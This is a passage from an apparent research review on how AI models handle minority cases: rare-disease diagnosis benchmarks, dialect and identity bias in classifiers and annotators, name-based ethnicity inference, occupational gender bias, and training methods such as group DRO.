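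The 80% figure sounds worse than it is, because a model failed unless its list contained every correct diagnosis and no incorrect one. A list with one omission counted the same as a list with nothing right. The average accuracy over all questions, which seems to give credit for partly correct answers, was between 81% and 90%. A statistical model of that accuracy put differential diagnosis about 21 percentage points below final diagnosis. Some of this gap is to be expected, because the models had seen the test results by the final stage, and naming one disease is easier than reproducing an expert's whole list.

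The models are weak at the early stage, but premature closure is only one explanation. Lists with too few diagnoses would support that explanation and lists with too many would point to the opposite fault, but a failure rate can't distinguish between them. Rao and colleagues also left optional reasoning settings off. The models designed for reasoning still did better overall, which suggests that the scores understate what the same models could do with those settings on.

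A study of 1,200 clinical documents by Du and colleagues (2026), described by Jiang and colleagues, offers some independent support. Experts' statements in the documents carried one of five levels of certainty, and models kept the original level less than half the time. They sometimes turned a "possible" finding into a definite one, as premature closure would predict. They also sometimes made a definite finding vague, a different mistake that could lead a doctor to repeat a test unnecessarily.

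## Diagnosis of rare diseases

Language models often miss rare diseases, usually defined as those that affect fewer than one person in 2,000. A model may not have learned enough about the disease, or it may have learned enough but be biased toward more common ones. The patient's record may also contain too little evidence of the rare disease, in which case a common diagnosis can be the best guess. The error is a majority default only when a bias toward common diseases overrides strong evidence in the record.

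### How to tell the explanations apart

In most studies, researchers ask a model for a ranked list of possible diagnoses. *Top-1 accuracy* is the share of cases in which the right disease comes first, and *top-10 accuracy* is the share in which it appears among the first ten. If the right disease is in fourth place, the model must have learned something about it. If it is missing from the list, the model may not have learned about it or may have assigned it too low a probability to include it.

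Further comparisons can help explain why a model missed a diagnosis. If a simple program finds the disease by matching the patient's findings against written descriptions of diseases, the record contained enough evidence. If the model gets the diagnosis right only after seeing more test results, it had enough knowledge of the disease, but the first record contained too little evidence. If it succeeds only when it can look diseases up, it probably lacked that knowledge.

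### Why reported accuracy varies so much

In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026) pooled 15 studies covering 39,529 cases. The average top-1 accuracy was 43.3% (95% confidence interval 35.1% to 51.6%). This average is a poor guide to any particular system, because almost all of the variation between results (99.6%) reflected real differences rather than chance. Models working alone averaged 35.4%, while those with additions such as search tools or special training averaged 52.5%.

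The choice of test made an even bigger difference. Average accuracy was 52.0% on RareBench, where 29% of the diseases affect fewer than one person in a million, but 21.7% on the Phenopacket Store, where 53% are that rare. Nguyen and colleagues looked for this pattern only after their planned comparisons had failed to explain the spread in accuracy. The Phenopacket Store average also comes from only two results.

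Rarity can't be the whole explanation either. A third test, MAC Medline, has about the same share of extremely rare diseases as RareBench, yet the best models working alone scored 16% to 20% on it and 32% to 46% on RareBench. Each of MAC Medline's 301 cases is a different disease, whereas one part of RareBench has 624 cases of only 74 diseases, so a model can score highly there by diagnosing a few of those diseases well.

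### Comparison with rare-disease software

Hospitals already use software for these diagnoses. One widely used program, Exomiser, compares a patient's findings with profiles of known diseases and usually also uses genetic data. In *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy...*, Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026) compared Exomiser with seven language models on 5,213 published cases from the Phenopacket Store. Every system received only clinical findings, with no genetic data. The best language model was o1-preview, from 2024.

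Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis*, gave GPT-4o 4,917 cases from the same collection in ten languages. The table shows where each system placed the right disease:

| System | First | Second to tenth | Not in the first ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exomiser, clinical findings only | 35.5% | 23.0% | 41.5% |
| o1-preview | 23.6% | 13.2% | 63.2% |
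| GPT-4o, English prompts | 19.9% | 11.3% | 68.8% |

When the language models did not rank the correct disease first, they usually left it out of their top ten suggestions. In some of these cases, the model may have listed the disease under a name that the scoring program didn't recognise. GPT-4o's prompt stated that the patient had a genetic disease, which rules out influenza and most other common illnesses. A preference for common illnesses therefore can't explain many of GPT-4o's errors, though the model may still have favoured well-known genetic diseases over obscure ones.

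The "consistent performance" in the title of the ten-language study means that accuracy was similar across languages, so it doesn't conflict with the other results. GPT-4o's top-1 accuracy ranged from 16.9% to 20.6% in the nine languages other than English. Czech makes up about 1% of web pages and English 43%, but GPT-4o was right 18.0% of the time in Czech, two points less than in English. It could evidently apply what it had learned in one language to another, but it missed most of the diseases in every language.

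### Whether the findings were enough

Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, tested whether the findings in these cases were sufficient for a diagnosis. They wrote a simple matching program and compared it with language models on a newer version of the Phenopacket Store. They called a disease ultra-rare if it affects fewer than one person in 100,000. Top-1 accuracy was as follows:

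| System | Less rare diseases | Ultra-rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Eight small open models | 7% to 41% | 0.7% to 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning at length | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Matching program | 31.4% | 25.6% |
| Exomiser, clinical findings only | 21.2% | 13.3% |

The matching program found about a quarter of the ultra-rare diseases, so a lack of information in the records can't explain why the small models found almost none. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models failed to use the evidence they were given. But the program can look up a description of every disease, while a model has to rely on what it learned in training. The models may have failed because they hadn't learned which diseases the findings indicate.

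The program also had an unfair advantage. One person entered 98.7% of the cases and also wrote many of the disease profiles, sometimes from the same publications, so the program was partly matching patients with profiles based on those same patients. The 25.6% figure excludes profile entries supported only by the patient's own publication. Excluding every entry that publication supports, which is probably too strict, lowers the figure to 5.2%. Exomiser relies on similar profiles, so it may have had the same advantage over o1-preview.

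It is also unclear whether newer models have overtaken Exomiser. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better in this comparison, but Exomiser was scored on naming the right gene and the models on naming the right disease. Reese and colleagues had scored Exomiser and language models on diseases, and counted closely related subtypes as correct.

Part of the gap between the two columns comes from a few famous diseases. One of them, neurofibromatosis type 1, accounts for more than a third of the less rare cases in the collection. When every disease counts equally, the small models are two to six times as accurate on less rare diseases as on ultra-rare ones, down from about nine to 25 times. Jiang and colleagues also discuss a contrary result by Haichao Chen and colleagues (2026), who found that accuracy depended on how often a disease appears in PubMed, a database of medical papers, and did not fall as diseases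 got rarer. This would fit the earlier finding that models answer best about facts that appear in many documents. The two studies used different cases, and neither could fully separate how rare a disease is from how much has been written about it.

### What more information changes

Wang, Yang and Guo (2026), in *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, gave four models the patient's history first and the examination and test results afterwards. Half of the 56 cases were chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a common lung disease. The others were relapsing polychondritis, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks cartilage in several parts of the body. The table shows how often each model's leading diagnosis was right at the two stages:

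| Model | COPD, history only | COPD, with results | Polychondritis, history only | Polychondritis, with results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao 1.5 | 82% | 89% | 36% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89% | 93% | 32% | 71% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 89% | 93% | 11% | 25% |
| Leftdoctor GPT 3.5 | 89% | 82% | 7% | 29% |

Doubao and DeepSeek identified the rare disease in most cases once they had the results. They clearly had enough knowledge of the disease, so many of their early errors came from limited information. Kimi and Leftdoctor had the same results and still missed about three quarters of the cases, so they either lacked that knowledge or weighed the findings poorly. Even the best model remained less accurate on the rare disease than on COPD. With only 28 cases of each disease, the overall gain between stages was borderline statistically significant.

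Wang and colleagues also classified the mistakes in the final diagnoses of polychondritis. They attributed nine of the 61 mistakes to the model favouring a common disease despite identifying signs of the rare one. The largest category, with 21 mistakes, was ignoring negative evidence, such as a test result that ruled out the model's diagnosis. A preference for common diseases may also contribute to that mistake, but we can't tell from a wrong answer.

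The high COPD scores don't show that the models distinguished COPD from other diseases. A model that answered "COPD" for every patient with a chronic cough would do just as well on those cases, and the study had no patients with similar symptoms but a different disease.

*MoBayes* (2026) provides better evidence of a preference for common diseases. It used the same 49 diseases as MedEinst, the test of altered cases in the last section. GPT-5.4 did much worse on the rarest third of the diseases than on the other two thirds. A program that calculated probabilities from tables of symptoms, without considering how common each disease is, did almost equally well on all three. Many of the 49 diseases are in standard medical textbooks, so missing knowledge is a less likely explanation for GPT-5.4's errors than it would be for errors on an obscure genetic disorder.

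Longer records don't necessarily help. *MIMIC-RD* (2026) tested open models on 145 real hospital patients, whose notes contained about ten or more times as many findings as typical test cases. The models missed around 60% of the rare diseases, even though the findings came from the same notes as the diagnoses. A doctor's notes also describe old injuries, side effects and minor complaints, and a model has to identify which findings belong together.

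### DeepRare and other specialised systems

*An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepRare, a system that combines a language model with more than 40 tools. It searches medical literature and a database of solved cases, drafts a list of diagnoses, then looks up each candidate and reconsiders the list. Its average top-1 accuracy was 57.2%, compared with 33.4% for the best language model working alone, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning.

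DeepRare ranked the right disease first in 64.4% of 163 cases from a Shanghai hospital. Five physicians with at least ten years' experience in rare diseases averaged 54.6%. They could use search engines but not AI, and they worked from the same list of standardised findings as DeepRare, without seeing the patients. The comparison excludes 37 cases that physicians considered too poorly documented.

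In 168 patients from that hospital, adding genetic data raised DeepRare's top-1 accuracy from 39.9% to 69.1%, while Exomiser scored 55.9% with the same data. Because DeepRare uses Exomiser as one of its tools, this shows that a language model can add to such software, but not that it can replace it.

Three specialists reviewed 200 cases in which the right disease was missing from DeepRare's top five. They attributed 41% of the failures to weighing the findings wrongly, such as giving too much weight to a common antibody result and too little to a telltale enzyme level. In another 38.5%, DeepRare chose a disease so similar to the right one that clinical findings alone could not separate them. Only 2.5% were factual errors. DeepRare can look up what it doesn't know, and most of its remaining errors came from weighing evidence badly or having too little of it.

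A second system supports the idea that missing knowledge matters for a model working alone. In *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases*, Nguyen, Gray and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 medical databases and a written procedure based on how specialists work. Its top-1 accuracy on 1,243 published cases rose from 26.5% to 59.3%. On diseases missing from a standard catalogue, many of them probably described only recently, it rose from 10.7% to 60.7%. Because the model received the databases and the procedure together, the gain can't be credited to the databases alone.

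### What a wrong list does to physicians

Doctors will usually see a model's suggestions before deciding for themselves. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 28 physicians to each diagnose five patients with rare blood diseases. The physicians answered once without help, again after seeing ten suggestions from OpenAI's o1, and a third time after reading its reasoning. The suggestions helped recently trained physicians and those from specialties outside hematology, but made no significant difference to hematologists, who had already done well without help. The reasoning added no significant benefit.

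Yu and colleagues called a list "biased" if it omitted the right disease, whatever the reason. The odds that a physician's answer failed to improve were 45.9 times as high after a biased list as after one that included the right disease (95% confidence interval 6.2 to 5,868). The direction of the effect is well supported, but its size is almost unknown. Intervals this wide are typical when nearly everyone in one group has the same outcome.

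"Failed to improve" also covers physicians who repeated their first answer. Much of the effect may be the absence of help, since a physician who couldn't name the disease unaided would be unlikely to name it after reading ten wrong suggestions. The odds ratio doesn't show how often a wrong list led a physician to abandon a correct diagnosis. Physicians rated the wrong lists as less useful, but only after learning the true diagnosis, so the ratings don't show that they noticed the errors in time.

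Withholding a doubtful answer also carries a risk. Jiang and colleagues cite work by Jabbour and colleagues (2025) in which clinicians missed more diagnoses when a system hid its prediction than when they had no system. The clinicians took the missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the disease.

### Familiar cases and uncounted false alarms

Many test cases come from published reports that may be in a model's training data. Nguyen and colleagues rated all 19 results in their meta-analysis at high risk of bias, 18 of them partly because of possible overlap with training data. One specially trained system was right on 47.6% of cases when its training had covered the disease, but on only 7.0% when it had not.

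Accuracy can be much lower on hospital patients than on published cases. DeepRare scored 29% on records from a Boston hospital, about half its average, but 58% on records from the Shanghai hospital. The written procedure that more than doubled accuracy on published cases raised it only from 16.7% to 20.4% in 515 patients whom ordinary medical care had failed to diagnose. The model may have seen the published cases before, but these patients were unusually hard to diagnose, which could also explain the difference.

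Most of these tests also contain only patients with rare diseases. A model that suggested a rare disease to everyone with tiredness and joint pain would score no worse on them for doing so. In general practice, it would frighten many people and lead to needless medical tests. The symptom-table program in *MoBayes* has this weakness because it neglects base rates. Zhao and colleagues state that DeepRare is mainly for patients who already suspect a rare disease, and that screening everyone else is a separate problem.

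A test that includes common diseases can show whether gains on rare diseases reduce accuracy on common ones. In *MeDxAgent* (2026), a group of cooperating models questioned simulated patients and raised accuracy from 37.1% to 49.0% on rare diseases and from 56.3% to 61.1% on common ones. The gain on common diseases indicates that the system did not find more rare diseases simply by suggesting them to every patient.

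## Classification of people and language from minority groups

Besides rare diseases, minority cases include people from small groups and the text they write. Models misclassify them for three reasons. A model may have seen little of the group's language or few of its names. The training data may link the group with a label, such as "toxic", that most of its members don't deserve. Or the model may apply an average that is true of the group to someone whose own details suggest a different answer. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, more text in a dialect won't help a toxicity classifier if the people who labelled that text mistook the dialect for abuse.

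### Names that are rare in the data

*Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (Inoshita, 2026) tested how well GPT-4.1-mini could guess people's nationality from their names, with 99 nationalities to choose from. Its accuracy was 79.4% on the third of nationalities with the most names in the dataset and 72.5% on the third with the fewest. Macro-F1, which counts every nationality equally, was 0.35–0.44 on the first group and 0.26–0.31 on the second, depending on the prompt.

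The accuracy figures are more trustworthy than the macro-F1 scores for each third. With the same simple prompt, macro-F1 over all 99 nationalities was 0.765, and it is hard to see how every third could score so far below that. Each third's average may also have included nationalities from outside it that the model had wrongly predicted, which would score zero. The drop in accuracy probably understates the problem, because Inoshita left out 74 nationalities with fewer than 500 names and kept at most 800 names for each of the others, so the "rare" nationalities were only slightly rarer than the rest.

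GPT-4.1-mini classified Jordan Williams, who is Welsh, as American and Francis Zé, who is Cameroonian, as French. Most people named Jordan Williams may well be American, and if so, "American" is the best guess from the name alone. But it was a poor guess in this dataset, where Welsh names were about as common as American ones. A smaller model, XLM-RoBERTa, classified both men correctly after fine-tuning on the dataset, but it had learned the dataset's unusual base rates as well as its spelling patterns.

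According to the published counts, when GPT-4.1-mini got the nationality wrong, it got the region right 43% of the time, compared with 41% for XLM-RoBERTa. These figures don't support Inoshita's conclusion that the language model's mistakes tend to be in the right region of the world.

A small group can be easy to recognise if its names are distinctive. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash the names of 500 Lebanese voters from each of seven religious communities. The model identified 97% of the Armenian Orthodox but only 12% of the Roman Catholics, possibly because other Christians in Lebanon have similar names. More training text would do little to help a model distinguish communities that share names. Shared names may also explain why Gemini classified 0.2% of a sample of Costa Rican voters as Indigenous, compared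 with 2.4% in the census.

### Dialects that models and annotators misread

African American English is a dialect with its own consistent grammar and more than 30 million speakers. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) cites research that found language-detection software is more likely to misclassify the dialect as non-English. If developers use such software to select English training text, the dialect becomes even rarer in the training data.

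Language models also tend to switch out of African American English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six open models favored continuations in standard American English even when the preceding text was in the dialect. The strongest trigger was a double negative with a single negative meaning, as in "ain't nobody". This looks like a majority default, because the preceding text is good evidence that the writer will continue in the dialect. Frequency may not be the only cause, since developers also train these models to write in a standard style.

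In toxicity detection, the training labels can be wrong. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that features of African American English were correlated with toxicity ratings in widely used datasets. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in the dialect. Annotators who knew that a tweet was in the dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive, so some of the original labels probably came from unfamiliarity with the dialect.

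Annotators' prejudice may explain other errors. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2022 study in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate the dialect as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

Newer models still judge African American English differently from standard English. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote the same 20 short messages in both. Of 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, 18 labelled the African American English versions toxic more often. The average difference was 9 percentage points. Because all the models judged the same 20 pairs, their agreement is weak evidence of how large the difference would be for other messages.

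### False alarms on comments that name a group

A classifier can also react to words that name a group, regardless of who wrote them. Models learn this from datasets in which identity words appear mostly in abuse, as an earlier section explained. In 2024, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested whether commercial services have the same fault by sending about five million queries to five services that websites use to screen comments (*Lost in Moderation*, 2025).

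One experiment replaced words for minority groups with words for the corresponding majority and compared the services' hate speech scores. On average, "gay" raised the score by 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect was smaller for most other groups, and words for Latino people usually lowered the score. The rest of each sentence stayed the same, so these differences came from the group words.

The researchers also found that 85% of the HateXplain sentences containing these minority words were labeled hate speech. If half of all sentences in a training set are hate speech, a word with that percentage has a likelihood ratio of 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. A classifier that relied on such a word would raise its estimate of the probability that a comment is hate speech from 20% to 59% merely because the comment named a minority. The companies don't disclose what they trained their services on,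 so this is only a plausible explanation of the scores.

Relying on such words also causes a service to miss hate speech that avoids them. The table compares HateXplain, where most of the hate is explicit, with ToxiGen, a largely machine-written set in which it is implied:

| Service | HateXplain, false alarms | HateXplain, missed | ToxiGen, false alarms | ToxiGen, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 41% | 9% | 6% | 33% |
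| Amazon | 44% | 20% | 7% | 52% |
| Perspective | 42% | 21% | 1% | 75% |
| Microsoft | 61% | 10% | 16% | 64% |
| Google | 77% | 4% | 39% | 36% |

Four of the five services missed implied hate far more often than they flagged harmless text. Google's service also raised many false alarms. Of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, half of them harmless, it flagged 385. A minority group can therefore have its ordinary conversation removed and still get little protection from veiled abuse.

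Two of the researchers read a sample of the false alarms and judged that neutral mentions of a group caused between 6% (Perspective) and 27% (Microsoft) of them. Others involved slurs that a group had reclaimed, or replies that quoted abuse to condemn it. The researchers also considered between 2% and 13% of the sampled texts to be hate speech, despite their "harmless" labels.

### Occupations in *Bias in Bios*

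The correlation between gender and occupation can affect who gets work. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) trained classifiers to identify people's occupations from online biographies, and measured what share of the women and of the men in each occupation they classified correctly. The gaps between those shares correlated with the existing gender imbalances in those occupations. Deleting first names and pronouns did not fully remove the gaps, because other words in the biographies were proxies for gender.

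De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that such errors may compound existing imbalances. If 15% of surgeons are women, and a classifier recognises 70% of male surgeons but only 55% of female ones, women make up 12% of the surgeons it finds. A recruiter who searched with this classifier would therefore see a smaller share of women than the profession has. If a later model learned from the recruiter's choices, its training data would be even more skewed.

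Language models not trained on the task make similar errors. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) reports that a model identified occupations from these biographies more accurately when the person's first name fitted the occupation's stereotype.

Overall accuracy can hide this. In *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), Llama 3.1 was right about 76% of the women and 69% of the men, a gap of about 7 points. Within occupations, the typical gap between women and men was 28.5 points (the root mean square, which gives large gaps extra weight). Gaps that favour women in some occupations and men in others largely cancel in the overall figures. Chance probably enlarged the 28.5-point figure, because the test used a reduced version of the dataset, which may have left few people in some occupations.

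### Judging a writer by dialect

Linguists have long studied prejudice against dialects with the *matched guise* technique, in which listeners hear recordings in different dialects and judge what each speaker is like. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann et al., 2024) adapted the technique to language models, using tweets in African American English and standard English versions of them. The models associated the writers of the African American English versions with more negative traits, such as "lazy" and "dirty", though the prompts did not mention race. Larger models and training on human feedback did not solve the problem.

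Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models score 2,019 such pairs of tweets on 12 traits, from 1 to 5. They measured the difference as

*d* = average difference in score / standard deviation of the differences

By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When the models scored each tweet separately, standard English had an advantage of about 0.6 to 0.7 on "articulate" and less than 0.2 on "determined". When they scored both versions together, DeepSeek-V3's differences grew by 52% on average, but the increase was not consistent in other versions of Llama. The increase needn't mean a stronger prejudice, because showing a model two versions of the same tweet may itself lead it to score them differently. However, a tool that ranks job applicants would make the same kind of comparison.

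Törnberg's experiment included 15 short self-introductions, for which the differences were much larger than for toxicity. When the text was in dialect, the 19 models were on average 69 percentage points less likely to label the writer educated and 31 points less likely to label the writer hireable. Every model rated the dialect versions lower on both questions. But the experiment had no version in equally informal standard English, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to informality.

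The hiring result reversed when only the person's name changed. All 19 models rated people with Arab or Black names as more hireable than people with White names, by an average of 7.6 points for Arab names and 3.1 for Black names. An audit that tested only names would therefore find no discrimination against Black applicants in hiring. Törnberg suspects that developers have trained their models against name-based hiring bias, which auditors often check for, and overcorrected. The correction seems to have been narrow, since 18 of the 19 models still rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined.

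The pattern extends beyond race and English. Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, found that nearly all the models they tested associated dialect speakers with being uneducated, and more strongly when the prompt named the dialect. The models also reproduced the favourable stereotype that dialect speakers are friendly, which fits the idea that the models learned what people commonly say about dialect speakers, good and bad.

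### Exaggerated averages in medicine

In medicine, group membership can be evidence, because many diseases are more common in one sex, age group or ancestry, but a model can give it too much weight. In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases in health care*, Zack and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to describe typical patients with various diseases and compared the patients' demographics with real US figures. GPT-4 exaggerated the differences between groups. For example, sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, is more common in Black Americans than in White Americans, but almost all of GPT-4's patients with it were Black.

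If 60% of patients with a disease are women, a model that always describes the most likely patient will describe only women, even if its probabilities are accurate. A student who learned from these descriptions would get a false picture of the disease, but the descriptions don't show how the model would diagnose a man. Zack and colleagues therefore also varied race and sex in otherwise identical cases. GPT-4 was more likely to list a possible diagnosis if it fitted a stereotype of the patient's group.

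In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases and varied only the patient's social group. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ patients, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as was medically justified. They recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as rich.

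The labels all changed the text in a similar way, so the earlier finding that rewording alone can change a model's answer can't easily explain why some labels led to many more mental health assessments than others. Even if depression is more common in a group, that is little reason to recommend a mental health assessment for someone who came to hospital with a broken ankle.

### Whether to use an accurate average about a person

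When a group average is accurate and relevant, Bayes' rule applies to people as it does to anything else, and ignoring a real difference can harm the group concerned. If a disease affects 4% of one group and 1% of everyone else, a finding with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises the probability of disease to 45% for a member of that group and 17% for other people. A doctor who gave both patients the same estimate would underestimate the danger to the first.

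There are moral objections to using such averages even when they are accurate. An average that is right about 80% of a group is wrong about the same 20% every time someone uses it, so one person may lose job after job because of it while someone from another group never loses any. The average may also result from earlier exclusion, as when few women are surgeons because hospitals refused to train them, and using it as evidence helps keep women out. Many people also think that everyone is entitled to be judged on their own conduct. Some philosophers go further and hold that a belief needs more evidence to be justified when being mistaken would be morally worse, a view called *moral encroachment*.

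Separating the estimate from the decision resolves much of the disagreement. The first section's formula for when to act already accounts for how bad each mistake would be, so a lender or employer could keep an accurate estimate but require much stronger evidence before acting on it against someone. This would not satisfy someone who objects to the estimate itself, and it requires somebody to decide how heavily to weigh an injustice against other harms.

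Generated text raises another problem, because a model writing a story about a nurse has to choose the nurse's gender with no real person to base it on. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) compares the genders that OLMo 3, an open model, assumes for workers in 15 occupations against US employment figures. The researchers use those figures as a reference point and state explicitly that they are not a target.

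People themselves are inconsistent about these averages. Vitali and Banaji's doctor-and-nurse experiment, described in the first section, built on a 2019 study by Cao and colleagues. In that study, participants' own estimates reflected the fact that more doctors are men. But when told that a man and a woman had both performed surgery, 93% said the two were equally likely to be doctors. Participants also rated a person who thought the man was more likely to be a doctor as unfair and unintelligent, and often called that person sexist.

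Suppose someone believes there is a 70% chance that the man is the doctor, and that doctors are 20 times as likely as nurses to have operated. They should then be 98% sure that the man is the doctor if they learn that he has operated, and 90% sure that the woman is if they learn that she has. The evidence removes most of the difference between the two but not all of it, so on these numbers it is correct to hold the condemned opinion that a man who has operated is more likely to be the doctor than a woman who has.

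Vitali and Banaji found what they call *Bayesian hypocrisy* in GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet too. The models first gave a man a higher prior probability than a woman of being an airline pilot. They then rated the person with the opinion about surgeons for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence on a scale from 1 to 7. The median ratings were 3 to 4 from people, 2 from GPT-4o and 1 from Claude. In a separate test, Claude gave this person none of the money it could share, but gave 15 cents to someone who thought the man and the woman were equally likely to be doctors.

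The charge of hypocrisy applies less to the models than to people. In nearly every trial of the earlier experiment, the models estimated that no nurses perform surgery. If that is true, anyone who has operated is certainly a doctor, and the opinion that the man is more likely to be a doctor is wrong. The estimates were too extreme, but the models' judgment that the opinion was inaccurate followed from them. They don't explain why Claude gave a small error the lowest possible rating for intelligence. Both models also condemned similar opinions about butchers, firefighters and construction workers, which people judged more mildly. The models seem to have learned a general rule against such statements and to apply it without considering the numbers. Both models are old, and the study did not include newer ones.

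### When a model overrides the local average

The strongest evidence that models can do better than a group average comes from the controversial task of guessing people's race when records don't include it. The standard method in the United States combines the racial breakdown of people with the same surname in the census with that of the area where the person lives.

Suppose a surname is twice as common among Black people as among White people. In an area with equal numbers of both, someone with this name has a 67% chance of being Black. In an area with nine White residents for every Black one, the chance is 18%, and the method would label that person White. This is the best guess from the surname and the area, but it is wrong about most Black people with that name who live there. A first name ten times as common among Black people would raise the chance from 18% to 69%.

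Dasanaike compared the census method with language models on 10,000 Florida voters who had reported their own race, with equal numbers from four categories. The models received each voter's full name and county. The table shows the share of each group that each method labelled correctly:

| Self-reported race | Census method | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 86.8% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
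| Black | 48.8% | 81.7% | 48.9% |
| Hispanic | 88.8% | 92.3% | 91.4% |
| Asian | 48.5% | 72.8% | 51.2% |
| All | 68.2% | 83.8% | 70.5% |

Gemini recognised far more of the Black and Asian voters than the census method did, and it did slightly better on White voters too, so its gain on minorities did not come from mislabelling the majority more often. GPT-4.1-mini did little better than the census method on minorities, so the advantage is limited to particular models. It is also lost when a model declines to answer, as Claude Haiku did for about half the voters in an earlier section.

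Dasanaike's abstract compares an accuracy of 84.7% for language models with 68.2% for the census method, but the two figures come from different samples. The 84.7% is for 300 voters, on whom the census method scored 79.8%. On the full sample, Gemini scored 15.6 points higher than the census method. About half of that lead came from having first names as input, since Gemini scored 76.0% when given only the surname and county.

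The equal-sized groups also put the census method at a disadvantage, because it assumes that each group's share of voters matches its share of the real population. Gemini's lead was smaller but still substantial on 1,000 local officials, about 65% of them White, where it scored 90.4% and the census method scored 84.5%.

The census method's error rate also depends on income. Among Black voters in North Carolina, it rose from about 40% in the poorest areas to over 65% in the richest, where the method tended to label them White. A study of Black incomes that used this method would therefore miss many of the highest earners and underestimate the group's average income. Gemini's errors showed no statistically significant trend with income, although the result was close to the threshold (*p* = 0.06).

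More information about a person does not always improve classification. When Dasanaike added party registration to the prompt, Gemini's accuracy on the 300 voters rose by two percentage points, or six people, which could be chance. A researcher could not safely use the resulting race labels to study how Black and White voters differ in their politics, because the model would have partly inferred each voter's race from their party.

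## Training methods that reduce the error

Ordinary training gives small groups of examples little influence on what a model learns, so most remedies increase that influence. A *group* here usually means one combination of a label and a cue, such as entailments whose hypothesis contains a negation word. Some remedies require a group label for every training example, and others require none.

### Balancing the groups

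The average loss weights each group's own average loss by the group's share of the data. In MultiNLI, entailments with a negation word make up 0.7% of the data. *Reweighting* gives every group equal weight instead, so each entailment with a negation word counts 44 times as much as one without. *Subsampling* discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest. In MultiNLI, that would leave 1,521 pairs in each of six groups and remove about 96% of the data.

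In Matton and colleagues' formula, λ(s) is the amount by which a cue shifts the answer. Balancing can work because it reduces λ(s) to zero. In balanced groups, the cue occurs equally often with both labels, so it no longer predicts the label on its own.

Making every group the same size also makes all labels equally common, so the training data no longer reflects the base rate. The developer can correct the model's predicted probabilities with Elkan's formula, or balance the cue within each label without changing how common each label is.

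Sagawa and colleagues balanced groups by sampling each one equally often. On CelebA, this raised worst-group accuracy from 47.8% with ordinary training to 83.3%. On MultiNLI, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 64.8%. They suspect the model learned the rare group at the expense of the others. Sampling groups equally does not adjust for how hard each one is to learn.

### Group DRO

*Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, adjusts the weights during training according to how badly the model is doing on each group. Its goal is to make the loss on the worst group as small as possible:

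minimise over θ: max over groups g of L_g(θ)

θ is the model's parameters, and L_g is the average loss on group g. MaxMin-RLHF applies the same idea to groups of users with different preferences.

Group DRO gives each group a weight q_g and alternates between two steps. It first raises the weights of groups with a high loss:

new q_g = q_g × e^(η L_g) / (sum of the same product over all groups)

The step size η controls how fast the weights move. It then changes the parameters to reduce the sum of q_g × L_g.

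Take the simplified model from the section on labelled data, which sees only whether a pair contains a negation word and gives such pairs a 76% probability of contradiction. Its loss is 0.27 on the contradictions among them and 2.27 on the entailments. With just these two groups, equal starting weights and an η of 0.5, one round looks like this:

| | Contradictions with negation | Entailments with negation |
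|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.27 | 2.27 |
| Weight under ordinary training | 88% | 12% |
| Starting weight in group DRO | 50% | 50% |
| Starting weight × e^(0.5 × loss) | 0.57 | 1.56 |
| New weight | 27% | 73% |

The entailments now have almost three times the influence of the contradictions, although there are only about a seventh as many. If the model could see only the negation word, the best it could do for the worse of the two groups would be to give both labels the same probability, so it has to compare the sentences to do better.

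Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO fails if the model can fit its training data perfectly. These are their results for BERT on new MultiNLI pairs:

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 20 passes through the data | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, 20 passes | 82.0% | 66.4% |
| Ordinary, 3 passes | 82.8% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, 3 passes | 81.4% | 77.7% |

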